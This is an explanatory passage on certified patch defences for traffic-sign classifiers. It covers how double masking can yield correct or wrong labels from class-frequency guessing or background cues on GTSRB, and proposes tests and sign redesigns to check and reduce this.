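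### What a network can use when the symbol is hidden

Some of the remaining cues are legitimate. *CARE* (2022) combines neural networks with logical rules in one classifier. It uses separate detectors for features such as octagonal, square and circular borders, and tests them on 12 classes of German road sign. An octagonal border identifies a stop sign even if a mask hides the word. Saxena and colleagues say that drawing more masks from the centre forces their network to rely on cues towards the edge.

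A round red border narrows a speed limit sign down only to a group of classes. If the digits are completely hidden, the network minimizes its average loss by giving each limit a probability equal to its frequency among training images that look the same under the mask. Its best single guess is the most common limit. Signs with that limit can therefore be classified correctly under the central masks, and even certified, although those masks hide their digits. The certificate is valid, but it reflects how common the limit is in the dataset.

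Such guesses can make double masking return the wrong label. Suppose the network predicts 50 whenever the digits are hidden, and the input is an 80 sign with no patch. Most one-mask copies get the label 80, but the copy with the digits covered gets 50. In the second round, that copy keeps the label 50 under every additional mask, so the defence returns 50. A detector that only checks whether the predictions agree would raise a false alert instead.

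Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't happen often. Double masking reduced their trained ResNet's accuracy on clean signs from 97.9% to 93.7%. A third of the images show speed limits, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the network had made the same guess for every speed limit sign with a covered centre. Either enough of the digits remain visible, or the guesses change when the second mask moves.

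The background may also reveal the class. With a 10% margin, roughly half the pixels in the crop of a round sign show its surroundings, and a 120 km/h sign is more likely to stand beside a motorway than in a village. GTSRB's training images come in sets of 30 photographs of the same physical sign, so the 26,640 training images that Saxena and colleagues used show only about 888 signs, or 21 per class on average. With so few signs, the type of road or the lighting could easily correlate with a particular speed limit by chance. The benchmark puts all photographs of a sign in either the training set or the test set, so a network can't score well just by recognising signs from training. It could still use regularities that hold in both sets.

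None of the traffic-sign studies discussed here tests which of these cues the network uses. Researchers could report certified accuracy separately for each speed limit. If accuracy were far higher for the most common limit than for the rest, guessing would be the likely reason. They could also cover the whole number and check whether the network still identifies the limit more often than it could by guessing from class frequencies. Any accuracy above that level would have to come from the surroundings or some other regularity. A third test would paste the digits from one sign onto another and check whether the network predicts the limit shown by the pasted digits or the limit on the original sign.

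Relying on the background matters more on the road than in the benchmark, because certified accuracy predicts performance only on images like those in the test set. A network that does so may lose its certificates in a city where the same signs stand in front of different scenery. The signs can also change. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) examined designs that differ between the two countries, along with proposed Austrian designs that had not yet been photographed in real settings. It was, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic comparison of how well machines read different designs.

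Changing the signs could also remove the problem. In a toy experiment with handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues gave each digit its own colour, so that even a small visible part revealed its class. This raised the share of images that a recovery method based on narrow bands could certify from 52.8% to 86.0%. They suggest varying the texture of traffic signs in the same way. If a 30 sign and an 80 sign differed over their whole surface, a small patch could no longer turn one into an exact copy of the other, and a classifier could learn to tell them apart with the digits covered.
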